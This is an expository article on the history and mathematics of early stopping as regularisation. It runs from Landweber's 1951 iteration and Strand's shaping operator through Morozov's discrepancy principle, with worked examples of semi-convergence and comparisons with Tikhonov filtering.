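# Early stopping as regularisation: from Landweber iteration to validation-based stopping of neural network training

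## Early stopping and the terms needed to follow its history

Early stopping means halting an iterative fitting procedure before it converges, to reduce the error caused by noise in the data. Such a procedure starts from a rough guess, often zero, and changes it in small steps, each of which improves the fit to the data. Because the data contain measurement errors, a closer fit helps only up to a point.

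Researchers encountered that point in two fields. One is the recovery of a signal from indirect measurements, such as sharpening a blurred photograph. The other is the training of neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a computer tunes to match a set of examples. In both fields, the mismatch with the data shrinks for as long as the procedure runs, while the distance to the truth typically shrinks at first and then grows. For signals, Jin (2022), in the lecture slides *Topics in Numerical Analysis II*, places the stopping point just before the solution starts to fit the noise. For networks, Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, wrote in the mid-1990s of a "folklore" that the generalisation error (the expected error on new examples from the same source) falls to a minimum and then rises as training continues. A few people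 noticed the similarity. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, called their network's behaviour "strikingly similar" to that of image reconstruction in emission tomography, a form of medical imaging that locates a radioactive tracer in the body.

The two fields grew up with different vocabularies, and much of the history is hard to follow without both.

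### Inverse problems and singular values

In a linear inverse problem, the goal is to recover an unknown $x$ from data $y = Ax$, where $A$ is a known linear operator. When $x$ and $y$ are finite lists of numbers, $A$ is a matrix. For example, a two-pixel camera might have a lens that mixes neighbouring light, so that the first reading is $0.55x_1 + 0.45x_2$ and the second is $0.45x_1 + 0.55x_2$. If the true brightnesses are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the exact readings are 2.10 and 1.90, and solving the two equations recovers 3 and 1.

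If the readings are slightly wrong, at 2.15 and 1.85, the same calculation gives 3.5 and 0.5. An error of 0.05 in each reading has become an error of 0.5 in each pixel. But if both readings are 0.05 too high, the answer is 3.05 and 1.05, and the error in each pixel is still only 0.05.

Singular values explain the discrepancy. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular directions to perpendicular directions, stretching or shrinking each one by a factor called its singular value. In the camera, a change that brightens both pixels equally passes through at full strength, so its singular value is 1, while a change that brightens one pixel and darkens the other shrinks to a tenth of its size, so its singular value is 0.1. Inversion undoes the shrinking by dividing by the singular value, and this scales noise as well as signal, so noise of size $\delta$ along a direction with singular value $\sigma$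 becomes an error of size $\delta/\sigma$.

Realistic problems have many such directions, and often no smallest positive singular value. This leads to the notion of an ill-posed problem. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Clason, 2020) gives Jacques Hadamard's three conditions for a problem to be well-posed: a solution exists for all data, it is unique, and it depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

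Differentiation is the standard small example. Suppose an instrument records a smooth curve $y(t)$ with error $\delta \sin(kt/\delta)$, which never exceeds $\delta$, and someone wants the curve's slope. The slope of the error is $k\cos(kt/\delta)$, which reaches $k$ however small $\delta$ is. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $k = 5$, readings accurate to a thousandth can give slopes that are wrong by 5. Clason calculates that the singular values of this problem are $\sigma_n = 2/((2n-1)\pi)$, for slopes on the interval from 0 to 1 and a curve that starts at zero. The later singular directions oscillate rapidly, and recovering the slope multiplies the noise in the fiftieth direction by more than 150.

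Strictly, the two-pixel camera is well-posed but ill-conditioned. It is well-posed because its matrix has an inverse, and the inverse of a matrix is always continuous. De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005) draw this distinction in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*. In practice, anyone who solves an ill-posed problem on a computer replaces it with a finite one, which is usually ill-conditioned. The remedy in both cases is regularisation, which is any method that makes a solution less sensitive to noise but introduces some bias. The best-known method is Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the solution. Statisticians call it ridge regression, and neural network users call it weight decay. Early stopping is another form of regularisation and needs no penalty term.

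### Gradient descent and the moment to halt

The procedure to be stopped is, in the simplest case, gradient descent. It measures the misfit by the squared length of the residual $y - Ax$, works out in which direction the misfit falls most steeply, and takes a step that way:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \omega A^{\top}(y - Ax_k).$$

Here $A^{\top}$ is the transpose of the matrix $A$, and $\omega$ is the step size, which neural network users call the learning rate. If $\omega$ is too large, the iterates overshoot and diverge. If it is very small, they converge to the same limit, but slowly.

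Suppose this iteration runs on the noisy camera readings 2.15 and 1.85, starting from zero with a step size of 1. After one step the estimate is 2.015 and 1.985. The sum of the two pixels is already right, but the picture is almost uniformly grey, because $A$ and $A^{\top}$ each shrink the difference between the pixels to a tenth of its size. Each step therefore closes only one per cent of the gap between the estimated difference and 3, the value that fits the noisy readings exactly. The true difference is 2. The estimate passes almost exactly through the truth, 3 and 1, around step 109 and then continues towards 3.5 and 0.5. The residual falls at every step and shows no kink near step 109.

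The reading errors in this example happen to favour early stopping. Had they gone the other way, giving 2.05 and 1.95, the iteration would have risen slowly towards a difference of 1 and never reached 2, so stopping early would only have made the result worse. Early stopping therefore cannot be guaranteed to help with every set of measurements in a problem this small. The case for it rests on its average effect over the noise, or on problems with many directions, where an unfavourable error in one tends to matter less.

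### Overfitting, bias and variance

Statisticians routinely study averages over the noise, usually in regression, where the task is to estimate an unknown function $g$ from pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y = g(x) + \text{noise}$. (The letter $x$ now stands for an input and no longer for the unknown.) Overfitting means matching features of one data set that would not recur in a new one.

Geman and colleagues explain the trade-off with two extreme estimates. Somebody could join the data points with straight lines. At each observed input this estimate is right on average, since the noise averages out to zero over repeated experiments, but in any one experiment it carries the full noise of that point. Or somebody could pick a fixed function in advance and ignore the data. Then the noise has no effect whatever, and the estimate is simply wrong wherever the guess was wrong. Bias is the gap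 between the average estimate, taken over many imagined data sets, and the truth. Variance is the average squared scatter of the individual estimates around their own average. For an estimate $f$ at a given input,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - g)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[f] - g\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big],$$

that is, mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance. The cross term vanishes because the scatter around an average is zero on average.

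The camera example shows how the number of steps moves an estimate between the two extremes. Suppose the same scene is photographed many times, and the error in the difference between the two readings has mean zero and a typical size of 0.1. At convergence, the estimated difference averages 2, the true value, with a typical scatter of 1. At step 109, it averages 1.33, with a scatter of about 0.67. Its mean squared error is lowest near step 160, where it is 0.8, compared with 1 at convergence. If the noise were a tenth as large, the best step would be about 600. The best step also depends on the true difference, which the photographer is trying to find out. Early stopping therefore needs a stopping rule, a procedure that chooses the iteration at which to halt using only the available information.

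Researchers who work on inverse problems make a very similar split under other names. Jin divides the error into an approximation error, which would remain after $k$ steps on perfect data and shrinks with $k$, and a data error, which comes from the noise and can grow with $k$. The main difference is that these researchers often treat the noise as an unknown but fixed disturbance no larger than some $\delta$, so they bound the worst-case error instead of averaging over the noise as a statistician would.

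### Training, validation and test sets

Neural network users rarely know how large the noise is, but they often have examples to spare. They commonly divide the examples into three sets. Of 1,000 labelled photographs, 700 might form the training set, on which the computer adjusts the weights. Another 150 form the validation set. The user measures the error on this set after every pass through the training set, and keeps the weights from the pass with the lowest validation error. The last 150 form the test set, which the user uses only to measure the final error.

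The third part is necessary because the validation error at the chosen pass tends to underestimate the error on new photographs. It is the lowest of many noisy numbers, so it is usually low partly by luck. A drawback of the division is that 300 of the photographs are not used to train the weights.

Older papers use these words differently. Amari and colleagues divide the examples in two and use one part, which they call the "testing" set, to decide when to stop. Today this is called the validation set. They call the procedure cross-validation, but Geman and colleagues use that term for leaving out one example, fitting on the rest, measuring the error on the omitted example, and repeating this for every example.

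### Regression as a linear equation

Fitting a function to examples and undoing a blur look like different tasks, but least-squares regression is itself a linear equation with noisy data. To fit a line $f(t) = a + bt$ to measurements at times 0, 1 and 2 is to look for the best approximate solution of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \\ y_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

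Nothing in this depends on the function being a line. De Vito and colleagues define a sampling operator $A_{\mathbf{x}}$ that takes a function $f$ to the list of its values at the $n$ training inputs, $(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$. The operator is linear even when $f$ is a complicated curve, because the values of a sum of two functions are the sums of their values. The average squared training error is then

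$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 = \|A_{\mathbf{x}}f - y\|^2,$$

with a norm that averages over the $n$ entries. This is the squared residual of the equation $A_{\mathbf{x}}f = y$, and gradient descent on it is the same iteration that sharpened the two-pixel photograph. The two vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| Inverse problems | Statistics and machine learning |
|---|---|
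| unknown signal | function to be estimated |
| operator | evaluation at the training inputs |
| noisy data | training outputs |
| squared residual | training error |
| step size | learning rate |
| approximation error, data error | bias, variance |

*On the connection between supervised learning and linear inverse problems* (Guastavino and Benvenuto, 2018) treats both as cases of one function approximation problem.

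The match is imperfect because the physics of the instrument usually fixes the operator in an inverse problem, whereas in learning the training inputs are often a random sample, which makes the operator random too. Statisticians call this random design. When they treat the inputs as given, they call it fixed design, which is much closer to a classical inverse problem.

The aims also differ. Someone restoring a photograph cares about the reconstruction error, which is the error in the pixels, while someone fitting a predictor cares about its outputs for new inputs. De Vito and colleagues point out that the second is a weaker demand. In the camera example, the bad estimate of 3.5 and 0.5 is off by half a unit in each pixel, but passing it back through the lens gives readings within 0.05 of the exact ones. A result about one kind of error therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

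Neural networks fit the scheme less well because their outputs do not depend linearly on their weights. Results about linear equations are at best approximate for these networks, and later researchers had to find out how useful they were as a guide.

Still, the overlap is large enough to raise the question of who knew what about stopping, and when. In *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) date the idea to the 1970s and find little theoretical justification for it before the 1990s. Their account needs checking against the older papers.

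The cases are in roughly chronological order. The first are Landweber's 1951 iteration, Strand's 1974 analysis of it, and the rules for stopping on noisy data that appeared between 1966 and 1987. The next are the first networks stopped on held-out data, the mathematical analyses of stopped training in the 1990s, Prechelt's comparison of fourteen stopping criteria, and the work of Caruana, Lawrence and Giles on large networks. The last are the work that led from boosting (building a predictor by adding up many simple ones) back to Landweber's iteration, stopping rules computed from the training data alone, and the deep image prior (a network fitted to a single degraded image).

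## Landweber's iteration and Strand's analysis of it, 1951 to 1974

Researchers in inverse problems use the name Landweber iteration for gradient descent with a constant step, applied to a linear equation. Louis Landweber was a ship hydrodynamicist at the David Taylor Model Basin, a US Navy laboratory. In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *An Iteration Formula for Fredholm Integral Equations of the First Kind* (1951), he set out to calculate how a fluid flows around long, round bodies such as airships and torpedoes. The Model Basin also issued his report on the same problem, *The Axially Symmetric Potential Flow About Elongated Bodies of Revolution* (1951).

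### The flow problem

Landweber assumed a fluid without friction. For such a fluid, engineers can replace the solid hull with a line of imaginary doublets along its axis. (A doublet is a source and a sink of fluid placed very close together.) They then adjust the strengths of the doublets until the combined flow runs exactly along the surface of the hull. If $y(x)$ is the radius of the hull at position $x$, and $m(t)$ is the doublet strength per unit length at position $t$, the condition is

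$$\int_a^b \frac{m(t)}{\left[(x-t)^2 + y(x)^2\right]^{3/2}}\,dt = \frac{1}{2}\quad\text{for every } x.$$

The unknown $m$ appears only under the integral sign, which makes this a Fredholm integral equation of the first kind. Such equations are typically ill-posed because integration smooths $m$, so two very different functions $m$ can give almost the same left-hand side.

Landweber already had a good first guess from a rule by the aerodynamicist Max Munk, which sets $m = y^2/4$ and so makes the doublet strength proportional to the hull's cross-sectional area. He lacked a way to improve the guess step by step. Mathematicians had long used Neumann's iteration for equations of the second kind, in which the unknown also appears outside the integral, but Landweber cited a remark by Hellinger and Toeplitz that no iterative method was available for equations of the first kind.

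The existing alternatives were unattractive. In 1927, Theodore von Kármán had replaced the integral equation with a set of simultaneous linear equations, but the work became very laborious when he used many of them. Weinig had tried an iteration in 1928, found that it diverged, and recommended extrapolating one step backwards from it. A classical theory by Schmidt and Picard gives the solution as a series in what are now called the equation's singular functions, which are the equivalent of singular directions when the unknown is a function rather than a list of numbers. Landweber thought the series had little practical value because the singular functions are tedious to compute.

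### What Landweber proved, and where he stopped

In the notation used so far, Landweber's formula is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + A^{*}(y - Ax_k),$$

where $A^{*}$ is the adjoint of $A$, which for a real matrix is simply the transpose. The formula has no step size. Instead, Landweber multiplied the whole equation by a constant chosen so that the squared singular values added up to at most 2, which has the same effect.

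He proved three convergence theorems. The most general is that $A^{*}(y - Ax_k)$ tends to zero even if the equation has no solution. The fitted data $Ax_k$ also approach $y$ in mean square if the singular functions can represent $y$. His proof that the iterates themselves converge requires that a solution exists, that the singular functions can represent it, and that the starting guess has a suitable form (zero qualifies). The fit to the data can therefore keep improving even when no solution exists.

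Convergence in mean square allows the error to grow at individual points, which Landweber called a "disagreeable possibility". He advised checking the error at every step and stopping when it became unacceptably large anywhere. Clason quotes Landweber's comment that such a sequence "may give useful successive approximations" when the equation has no solution. In the dissertation, Landweber continues the same sentence with the advice about stopping.

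Landweber used "error" to mean the mismatch in the equation, which he could calculate. He could not calculate the distance to the true solution. He did not discuss measurement noise in his dissertation. His data were the outline of a hull, which he knew from a formula.

His worked example departs from the theory in another way. Applying $A^{*}$ at every step would have greatly increased the numerical work, which two assistants helped him carry out, so he left it out. He used

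$$m_{i+1}(x) = m_i(x) + \tfrac12\, y(x)^2\left[\tfrac12 - \int_a^b \frac{m_i(t)}{\left[(x-t)^2 + y(x)^2\right]^{3/2}}\,dt\right],$$

which adds a multiple of the mismatch directly. He acknowledged that his convergence theorems did not cover this version. He expected at least the first few steps to help, for physical reasons, and planned to stop if the errors began to grow.

The hull in Landweber's example had the profile $y^2 = 0.04(1 - x^4)$ and was five times as long as it was wide. He wanted the calculated surface to deviate from the true one by at most one per cent of the maximum radius. In the middle of the hull, his measure of the mismatch fell from 0.001244 to 0.000311, 0.000071 and then 0.000010. At the end of the line of doublets, its size fell from 0.000565 to 0.000091 and 0.000041, but then rose to 0.000070. He stopped at that iteration, when the largest deviation was about one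 per cent.

The rise probably occurred because the equation had no exact solution. Landweber cited von Kármán's observation that only exceptional hull shapes correspond exactly to a distribution along the axis. The dissertation's second method solves for the fluid's speed along the hull and leads to an equation that does have a solution. When he iterated on that equation for the same hull, the mismatch at the point nearest the nose fell from 0.0778 to 0.0020 over four rounds, without rising at any round.

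Landweber therefore recommended and used stopping before convergence in 1951, nearly two decades before the 1970s, to which Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu date early stopping. But he was not yet doing early stopping in the sense used here, because his purpose was to limit the damage from an unsolvable equation rather than to reduce the error caused by noise. The two situations are related, because in a problem with infinitely many singular values, noise usually turns data that have a least-squares solution into data that do not. Clason shows that Landweber iteration converges if and only if such a solution exists, and otherwise diverges.

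In the Soviet Union, Fridman's two-page note *Method of successive approximations for a Fredholm integral equation* (1956) treated equations of the first kind. The journal *Uspekhi Matematicheskikh Nauk* had received it in March 1954.

### From the iteration to filter factors

To see what a finite number of steps does to noisy data, it helps to follow one singular direction at a time. Put the step size $\omega$ back into the formula and start from $x_0 = 0$:

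$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \omega A^{*}(y - Ax_k) = (I - \omega A^{*}A)\,x_k + \omega A^{*}y.$$

Let $v_i$ be the singular directions on the side of the unknown and $u_i$ the matching directions on the side of the data, so that $Av_i = \sigma_i u_i$ and $A^{*}u_i = \sigma_i v_i$. Write $\xi_k$ for the component of $x_k$ along $v_i$, and $\eta$ for the component of $y$ along $u_i$. Because $A^{*}A$ multiplies $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$ and does not mix it with any other direction, the iteration breaks up into separate equations for single numbers. Dropping the index $i$,

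$$\xi_{k+1} = (1 - \omega\sigma^2)\,\xi_k + \omega\sigma\eta.$$

Full inversion would give $\eta/\sigma$. Subtracting this from both sides leaves

$$\xi_{k+1} - \frac{\eta}{\sigma} = (1 - \omega\sigma^2)\left(\xi_k - \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right),$$

so each step multiplies the remaining gap by $1 - \omega\sigma^2$. The gap starts at $-\eta/\sigma$, and after $k$ steps

$$\xi_k = \left[1 - (1 - \omega\sigma^2)^k\right]\frac{\eta}{\sigma}.$$

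The expression in square brackets, called the filter factor, is the fraction of the fully inverted component that the iteration has recovered after $k$ steps. Landweber stated the same formula as a lemma in 1951, with $\omega = 1$, but used it only to prove convergence.

The gap closes if $1 - \omega\sigma^2$ lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$. For this to hold in every direction with a nonzero singular value, the step size must satisfy $0 < \omega < 2/\sigma_1^2$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. *CNN-based regularisation for CT image reconstructions* (2022) proves that a condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient in finite dimensions. In directions with singular value zero, the iteration never changes the starting guess, because the data contain no information about those directions.

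When $\omega$ is in the upper half of its permitted range, the filter factors can exceed 1. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\omega = 1.5$, they are 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125 for the first three steps, so the estimate overshoots and oscillates before it settles. Keeping $\omega$ at or below $1/\sigma_1^2$ avoids this, and the rest of this section assumes this bound.

When $\omega\sigma^2$ is small, the filter factor is roughly $k\omega\sigma^2$ in the early steps, and the iteration needs about $1/(\omega\sigma^2)$ steps to recover 63 per cent of the component. With $\omega = 1$, that is 100 steps for a singular value of 0.1 and 10,000 steps for 0.01. The textbook *Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* therefore treats the number of steps as a regularisation parameter. In one of its numerical examples, with 64 unknowns and exact data, Landweber iteration and three other iterative methods all progress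 quickly at first, while they recover the components with the largest singular values, and then slow down. Landweber iteration is far slower than the method of conjugate gradients. Its slowness for small singular values also motivated faster variants, such as those in *Accelerated Landweber methods based on co-dilated orthogonal polynomials* (2012), that replace the power $(1 - \omega\sigma^2)^k$ with other polynomials.

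The filter factor also limits how much the noise can grow. It is at most 1 and at most $k\omega\sigma^2$, so it cannot exceed the square root of their product, $\sigma\sqrt{k\omega}$. Dividing by $\sigma$ shows that $k$ steps magnify the noise by at most $\sqrt{k\omega}$, however small the singular values are. After 175 steps with $\omega = 1$, this bound is about 13, whereas full inversion magnifies the noise by 100 in a direction with singular value 0.01.

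### Strand's shaping operator

A Landweber user has only two choices, the step size and the number of steps, and together they fix the filter factor in every direction. Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, added another. He studied the iteration

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + DA^{*}(y - Ax_k),$$

in which $D$ is a fixed linear operator that the user chooses in advance. Landweber had mainly wanted to know whether the iteration converges. Strand also analysed how it responds to each singular function, and derived a quantitative method of choosing $D$ to shape that response. He presented several examples with matrices and integral equations. His reference list includes Landweber, Fridman and a 1963 paper by Tikhonov, so by 1974 at least one author was working with the iterative and the penalty-based literature side by side.

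*Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* describes $D$ as a rational function of $A^{*}A$, that is, a ratio of two polynomials in it. Such an operator multiplies each singular direction $v_i$ by its own number $d_i$ and does not mix the directions. The derivation above then goes through with $d_i$ in place of $\omega$, and the filter factors become

$$1 - (1 - d_i\sigma_i^2)^k.$$

Setting every $d_i$ to $\omega$ gives Landweber's iteration. A larger $d_i$ speeds up recovery in direction $i$, as long as $d_i\sigma_i^2$ stays below 2, and a smaller one slows it. For a singular value of 0.1, Landweber's iteration with $\omega = 1$ takes about 160 steps to reach a filter factor of 0.8. With $d_i = 20$, the factor reaches 0.79 in seven steps.

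Later researchers used this freedom in image reconstruction. *Acceleration and filtering in the generalized Landweber iteration* describes a scheme that first uses one shaping matrix to recover the coarse features of an image, then switches to another that either speeds up the recovery of fine detail or suppresses it. The results resemble those of an inversion that discards the troublesome components, but the method does not require computing the singular values.

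### A three-component example of semi-convergence

In an example problem with three singular values, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the true solution has size 1 in each singular direction. The noise in each component of the data is independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. In the direction with singular value 0.01, the true signal contributes 0.01 to the data, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

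With $\omega = 1$, and with $f$ standing for the filter factor, the estimate in each direction is $f(1 + e/\sigma)$, where $e$ is the noise. It misses the truth by $-(1-f) + fe/\sigma$. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

$$(1 - f)^2 + f^2\,\frac{0.05^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The table gives their sum for each direction.

| Step | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.01$ | Total expected squared error |
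|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.820 | 0.998 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.234 | 0.983 | 1.22 |
| 175 | 0.0025 | 0.201 | 0.973 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.250 | 1.045 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.250 | 10.13 | 10.4 |
| limit | 0.0025 | 0.250 | 25 | 25.3 |

One step completely recovers the component with singular value 1. The 0.1 component behaves like the difference between the two pixels in the earlier camera example, and its error is lowest near step 160. The 0.01 component has its lowest error near step 392, but that error is 0.96, hardly better than leaving the component at zero. The total error is lowest at about step 174. From about step 3,600 onwards, the estimate is on average worse than the initial guess of zero.

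In this behaviour, called semi-convergence, the iterates first approach the true solution and then move away from it as they fit the noise. As in the camera example, the residual does not show when they begin to move away. Its expected square falls from 1.02 at the start to 0.0029 at step 175 and 0.00035 at step 10,000. Semi-convergence is still the reason for stopping the method. *Uncertainty Quantification for Landweber Iteration with Randomized Normal-Operator Approximation* (2026) cites it when treating the stopping index as a regularisation parameter, and mentions applications of the iteration to inverse scattering and X-ray transforms.

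The example also shows that early stopping recovers little of the signal in directions where the noise is stronger. At the best step, 0.97 of the remaining error of 1.18 comes from the 0.01 direction, where the iteration has recovered less than two per cent of the component. Stopping has still prevented an error of 25 in that direction.

Stopping anywhere from about step 75 to about step 950 keeps the expected error within 10% of its minimum. The range is this wide partly because the example has no singular values between 0.1 and 0.01. Someone with real data would still need a way to find a step in the range, such as the discrepancy principle, which stops the iteration when the residual has fallen to about the size of the noise.

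### Comparison with Tikhonov's filter

Tikhonov regularisation with penalty weight $\alpha$ minimises $\|Ax - y\|^2 + \alpha\|x\|^2$. Its solution is $(A^{*}A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^{*}y$, which has filter factors

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \alpha}.$$

This is also what Strand's scheme produces in a single step from zero, if $D$ is $(A^{*}A + \alpha I)^{-1}$.

For small singular values, Tikhonov's factor is about $\sigma^2/\alpha$ and Landweber's is about $k\omega\sigma^2$. The two agree if $\alpha = 1/(\omega k)$, so more iterations correspond to a weaker penalty. The following table compares the two factors with this $\alpha$ for the same three singular values and $\omega = 1$.

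| $\sigma$ | Landweber, $k = 175$ | Tikhonov, $\alpha = 1/175$ | Landweber, $k = 10{,}000$ | Tikhonov, $\alpha = 1/10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.828 | 0.636 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.0173 | 0.0172 | 0.632 | 0.500 |

The filters are nearly identical for components that are almost untouched or almost fully recovered, and differ most in between. If the steps are small, so that Landweber's factor is close to $1 - e^{-k\omega\sigma^2}$, the gap reaches its maximum of about 0.20 when $k\omega\sigma^2$ is about 2.5. The 0.1 direction at step 175 is close to this point. Mathematicians who analysed stopped training in the 1990s published several versions of this correspondence, with weight decay in the role of Tikhonov's penalty.

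The filters also approach 1 at different rates. Doubling the number of Landweber steps squares the fraction of a component that is still missing, so a missing tenth becomes a missing hundredth. Halving $\alpha$ only about halves that fraction once it is small. In the 0.1 direction with $\alpha = 1/10{,}000$, Tikhonov regularisation still misses one per cent of the component, while Landweber iteration after 10,000 steps misses only about $10^{-44}$ of it. The remaining bias in Tikhonov regularisation causes what later authors call saturation, a limit on how much the method can gain when the true solution is very smooth.

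Tikhonov regularisation can still do better than Landweber iteration. In the three-component example, its lowest expected squared error is 1.16, at $\alpha = 0.0025$, slightly below the 1.18 that Landweber iteration reaches. Under the rule $\alpha = 1/(\omega k)$, that weight corresponds to 400 steps, but Landweber iteration does best at 174, so the rule matches the shapes of the filters but not their best settings. Tikhonov's method does better here because the true components all have the same size. The best filter factor in each direction is then exactly Tikhonov's, with $\alpha$ equal to the noise variance divided by the squared size of a component.

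If the true component in the 0.01 direction is 0 instead of 1, the order reverses, and Landweber iteration reaches a lower expected squared error (0.209) than Tikhonov regularisation (0.226). The best filter would then block that direction completely and let most of the 0.1 component through, and Landweber's filter has a sharper transition between the two than Tikhonov's.

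## Rules for stopping when the data are noisy, 1966 to 1987

The formula for the best step in the three-component example contains the true solution, but someone with real data has only the residual and perhaps some idea of the instrument's accuracy. In 1966, the Soviet mathematician V. A. Morozov combined these two in what became known as the discrepancy principle. Even the true solution does not fit noisy data exactly, because its residual is the noise itself, so an estimate with a much smaller residual must have fitted some of the noise.

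From here on, $y$ stands for the exact data and $y^\delta$ for the noisy data, with $\|y^\delta - y\| \le \delta$. In Tikhonov regularisation, the user picks the largest penalty weight for which the residual is at most $\tau\delta$, where $\tau$ is a safety factor of 1 or a little more. In Landweber iteration, the user stops at the first step $k$ for which

$$\|y^\delta - Ax_k\| \le \tau\delta.$$

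For the two-pixel camera with readings of 2.15 and 1.85, the noise has size $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.071$. With $\tau = 1$, the rule stops at step 110, one step after the estimate comes closest to the truth. With the unfavourable readings of 2.05 and 1.95, the noise has the same size but the rule stops after a single step, when the estimated difference between the pixels is 0.01. Running to convergence would have given an estimate of 1, which is closer to the true difference of 2.

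### Why the error falls while the residual is large

Defrise and De Mol justified the rule for Landweber iteration in a 1987 conference paper on stopping rules. Hanke, in *A note on the nonlinear Landweber iteration*, credits them with the argument below but suspects that it goes back to 1970s work by McCormick and Rodrigue and by Alifanov and Rumyantsev.

Let $r_k = y^\delta - Ax_k$ be the residual, $e = y^\delta - y$ the noise and $x$ the true solution. Substituting the formula for $x_{k+1}$ and expanding the square gives

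$$\|x_{k+1} - x\|^2 - \|x_k - x\|^2 = \omega\left(2\langle e, r_k\rangle - 2\|r_k\|^2 + \omega\|A^{*}r_k\|^2\right).$$

The true solution has dropped out of the right-hand side, where the only unknown is now the inner product of the noise with the residual. This inner product is at most $\delta\|r_k\|$. If the step size is at most $1/\sigma_1^2$, the last term in the brackets is at most $\|r_k\|^2$. The change in squared error is then at most

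$$\omega\|r_k\|\left(2\delta - \|r_k\|\right),$$

which is negative as long as the residual is more than twice the noise level.

Tautenhahn and Hämarik removed the factor of two in 1999. In outline, $r_{k+1} = r_k - \omega AA^{*}r_k$, so the expression in brackets equals $2\langle e, r_k\rangle - \|r_k\|^2 - \langle r_k, r_{k+1}\rangle$. The last inner product is at least $\|r_{k+1}\|^2$, and $\|r_k\|^2 + \|r_{k+1}\|^2$ is at least $2\|r_k\|\|r_{k+1}\|$. The change is therefore at most

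$$2\omega\|r_k\|\left(\delta - \|r_{k+1}\|\right).$$

A step thus brings the estimate closer to the truth whenever the residual after that step still exceeds the noise level $\delta$. The error can also keep falling long after the residual has dropped below $\delta$, as it does with the unfavourable camera readings.

### Convergence and the number of steps

The same inequality limits how long the iteration can run. If $\tau$ is greater than 1, every step before the last lowers the squared error by at least $2\omega\tau(\tau - 1)\delta^2$. If the iteration starts from zero, the squared error is initially $\|x\|^2$. It cannot become negative, so the number of steps before the rule stops the iteration grows no faster than $1/\delta^2$ as the noise shrinks.

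Tomba (2013), in *Iterative regularization methods for ill-posed problems*, sets out the full result. For any exact data that the operator can produce, the stopped estimate converges to the true solution as $\delta$ tends to zero. (If several solutions fit, it converges to the smallest.) The speed depends on how little of the solution lies in directions with small singular values. Suppose that each component of the solution equals $\sigma_i^{2\mu}$ times the component of some element of bounded size, so that a larger $\mu$ means a smoother solution. Then

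$$k = O\left(\delta^{-2/(2\mu+1)}\right), \qquad \|x_k - x\| = O\left(\delta^{2\mu/(2\mu+1)}\right).$$

No method can guarantee a faster rate for all solutions of this kind. With $\mu = 1/2$, cutting the noise by a factor of 100 allows about 100 times as many steps and makes the guaranteed error about ten times smaller. Tikhonov regularisation combined with the discrepancy principle cannot guarantee a better rate than $\delta^{1/2}$ however smooth the solution is, whereas the guaranteed rate for Landweber iteration keeps improving as the solution gets smoother.

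The result requires a correct operator. If the model of the instrument is so faulty that no solution can come close to the exact data, the residual may never fall to the noise level, in which case the rule never stops the iteration.

### Early stopping that is too early

In the three-component example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each component, so its expected squared size is $3 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0075$. From the first step onwards, the expected squared residual is

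$$0.0125 \times 0.99^{2k} + 0.0026 \times 0.9999^{2k}.$$

Each coefficient is the squared signal in the data plus the noise variance. The direction with singular value 1 contributes nothing, because one step fits it completely. The sum is 0.00753 at step 46 and 0.00744 at step 47, so a threshold equal to the noise stops the iteration at step 47. The expected squared error is 1.42 at step 47, compared with 1.18 at the best step, which is near step 175.

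The rule stops early because the threshold allows for noise in all three directions, while the iteration has already fitted the noise in the first. That leaves 0.0025 of the allowance unused, so the residual can meet the threshold while it still contains unrecovered signal. At step 47, the 0.1 direction still contributes 0.0049 to the squared residual, of which 0.0039 is signal. At step 175, the expected squared residual is 0.0029, far below the threshold. With Defrise and De Mol's factor of two, the iteration would stop after one step, with a much larger error of 1.98.

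These figures describe the average residual, and a single experiment can differ considerably. If the noise is normally distributed, there is about a 9 per cent chance that the data in the weakest direction alone exceed the threshold. The iteration then continues until it fits them. With an error of two standard deviations in that direction, it would run for about 2,400 steps and return an estimate of 2.3 for a component whose true value is 1. The guarantee does not apply in this case because the noise is larger than the assumed $\delta$.

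*A discrepancy principle for the Landweber iteration based on risk minimization* (Benvenuto and Campi, 2019) addresses the tendency to stop early. It starts from the exact formula for the change in squared error and replaces the unknown inner product with its average. For independent noise of variance $s^2$, that average is $s^2$ times the sum of $1 - f_i$ over all directions of the data, where $f_i$ is the filter factor. The rule stops the iteration when the estimated change is no longer negative. The threshold therefore shrinks as the iteration fits more directions, which is the correction required in the three-component example.

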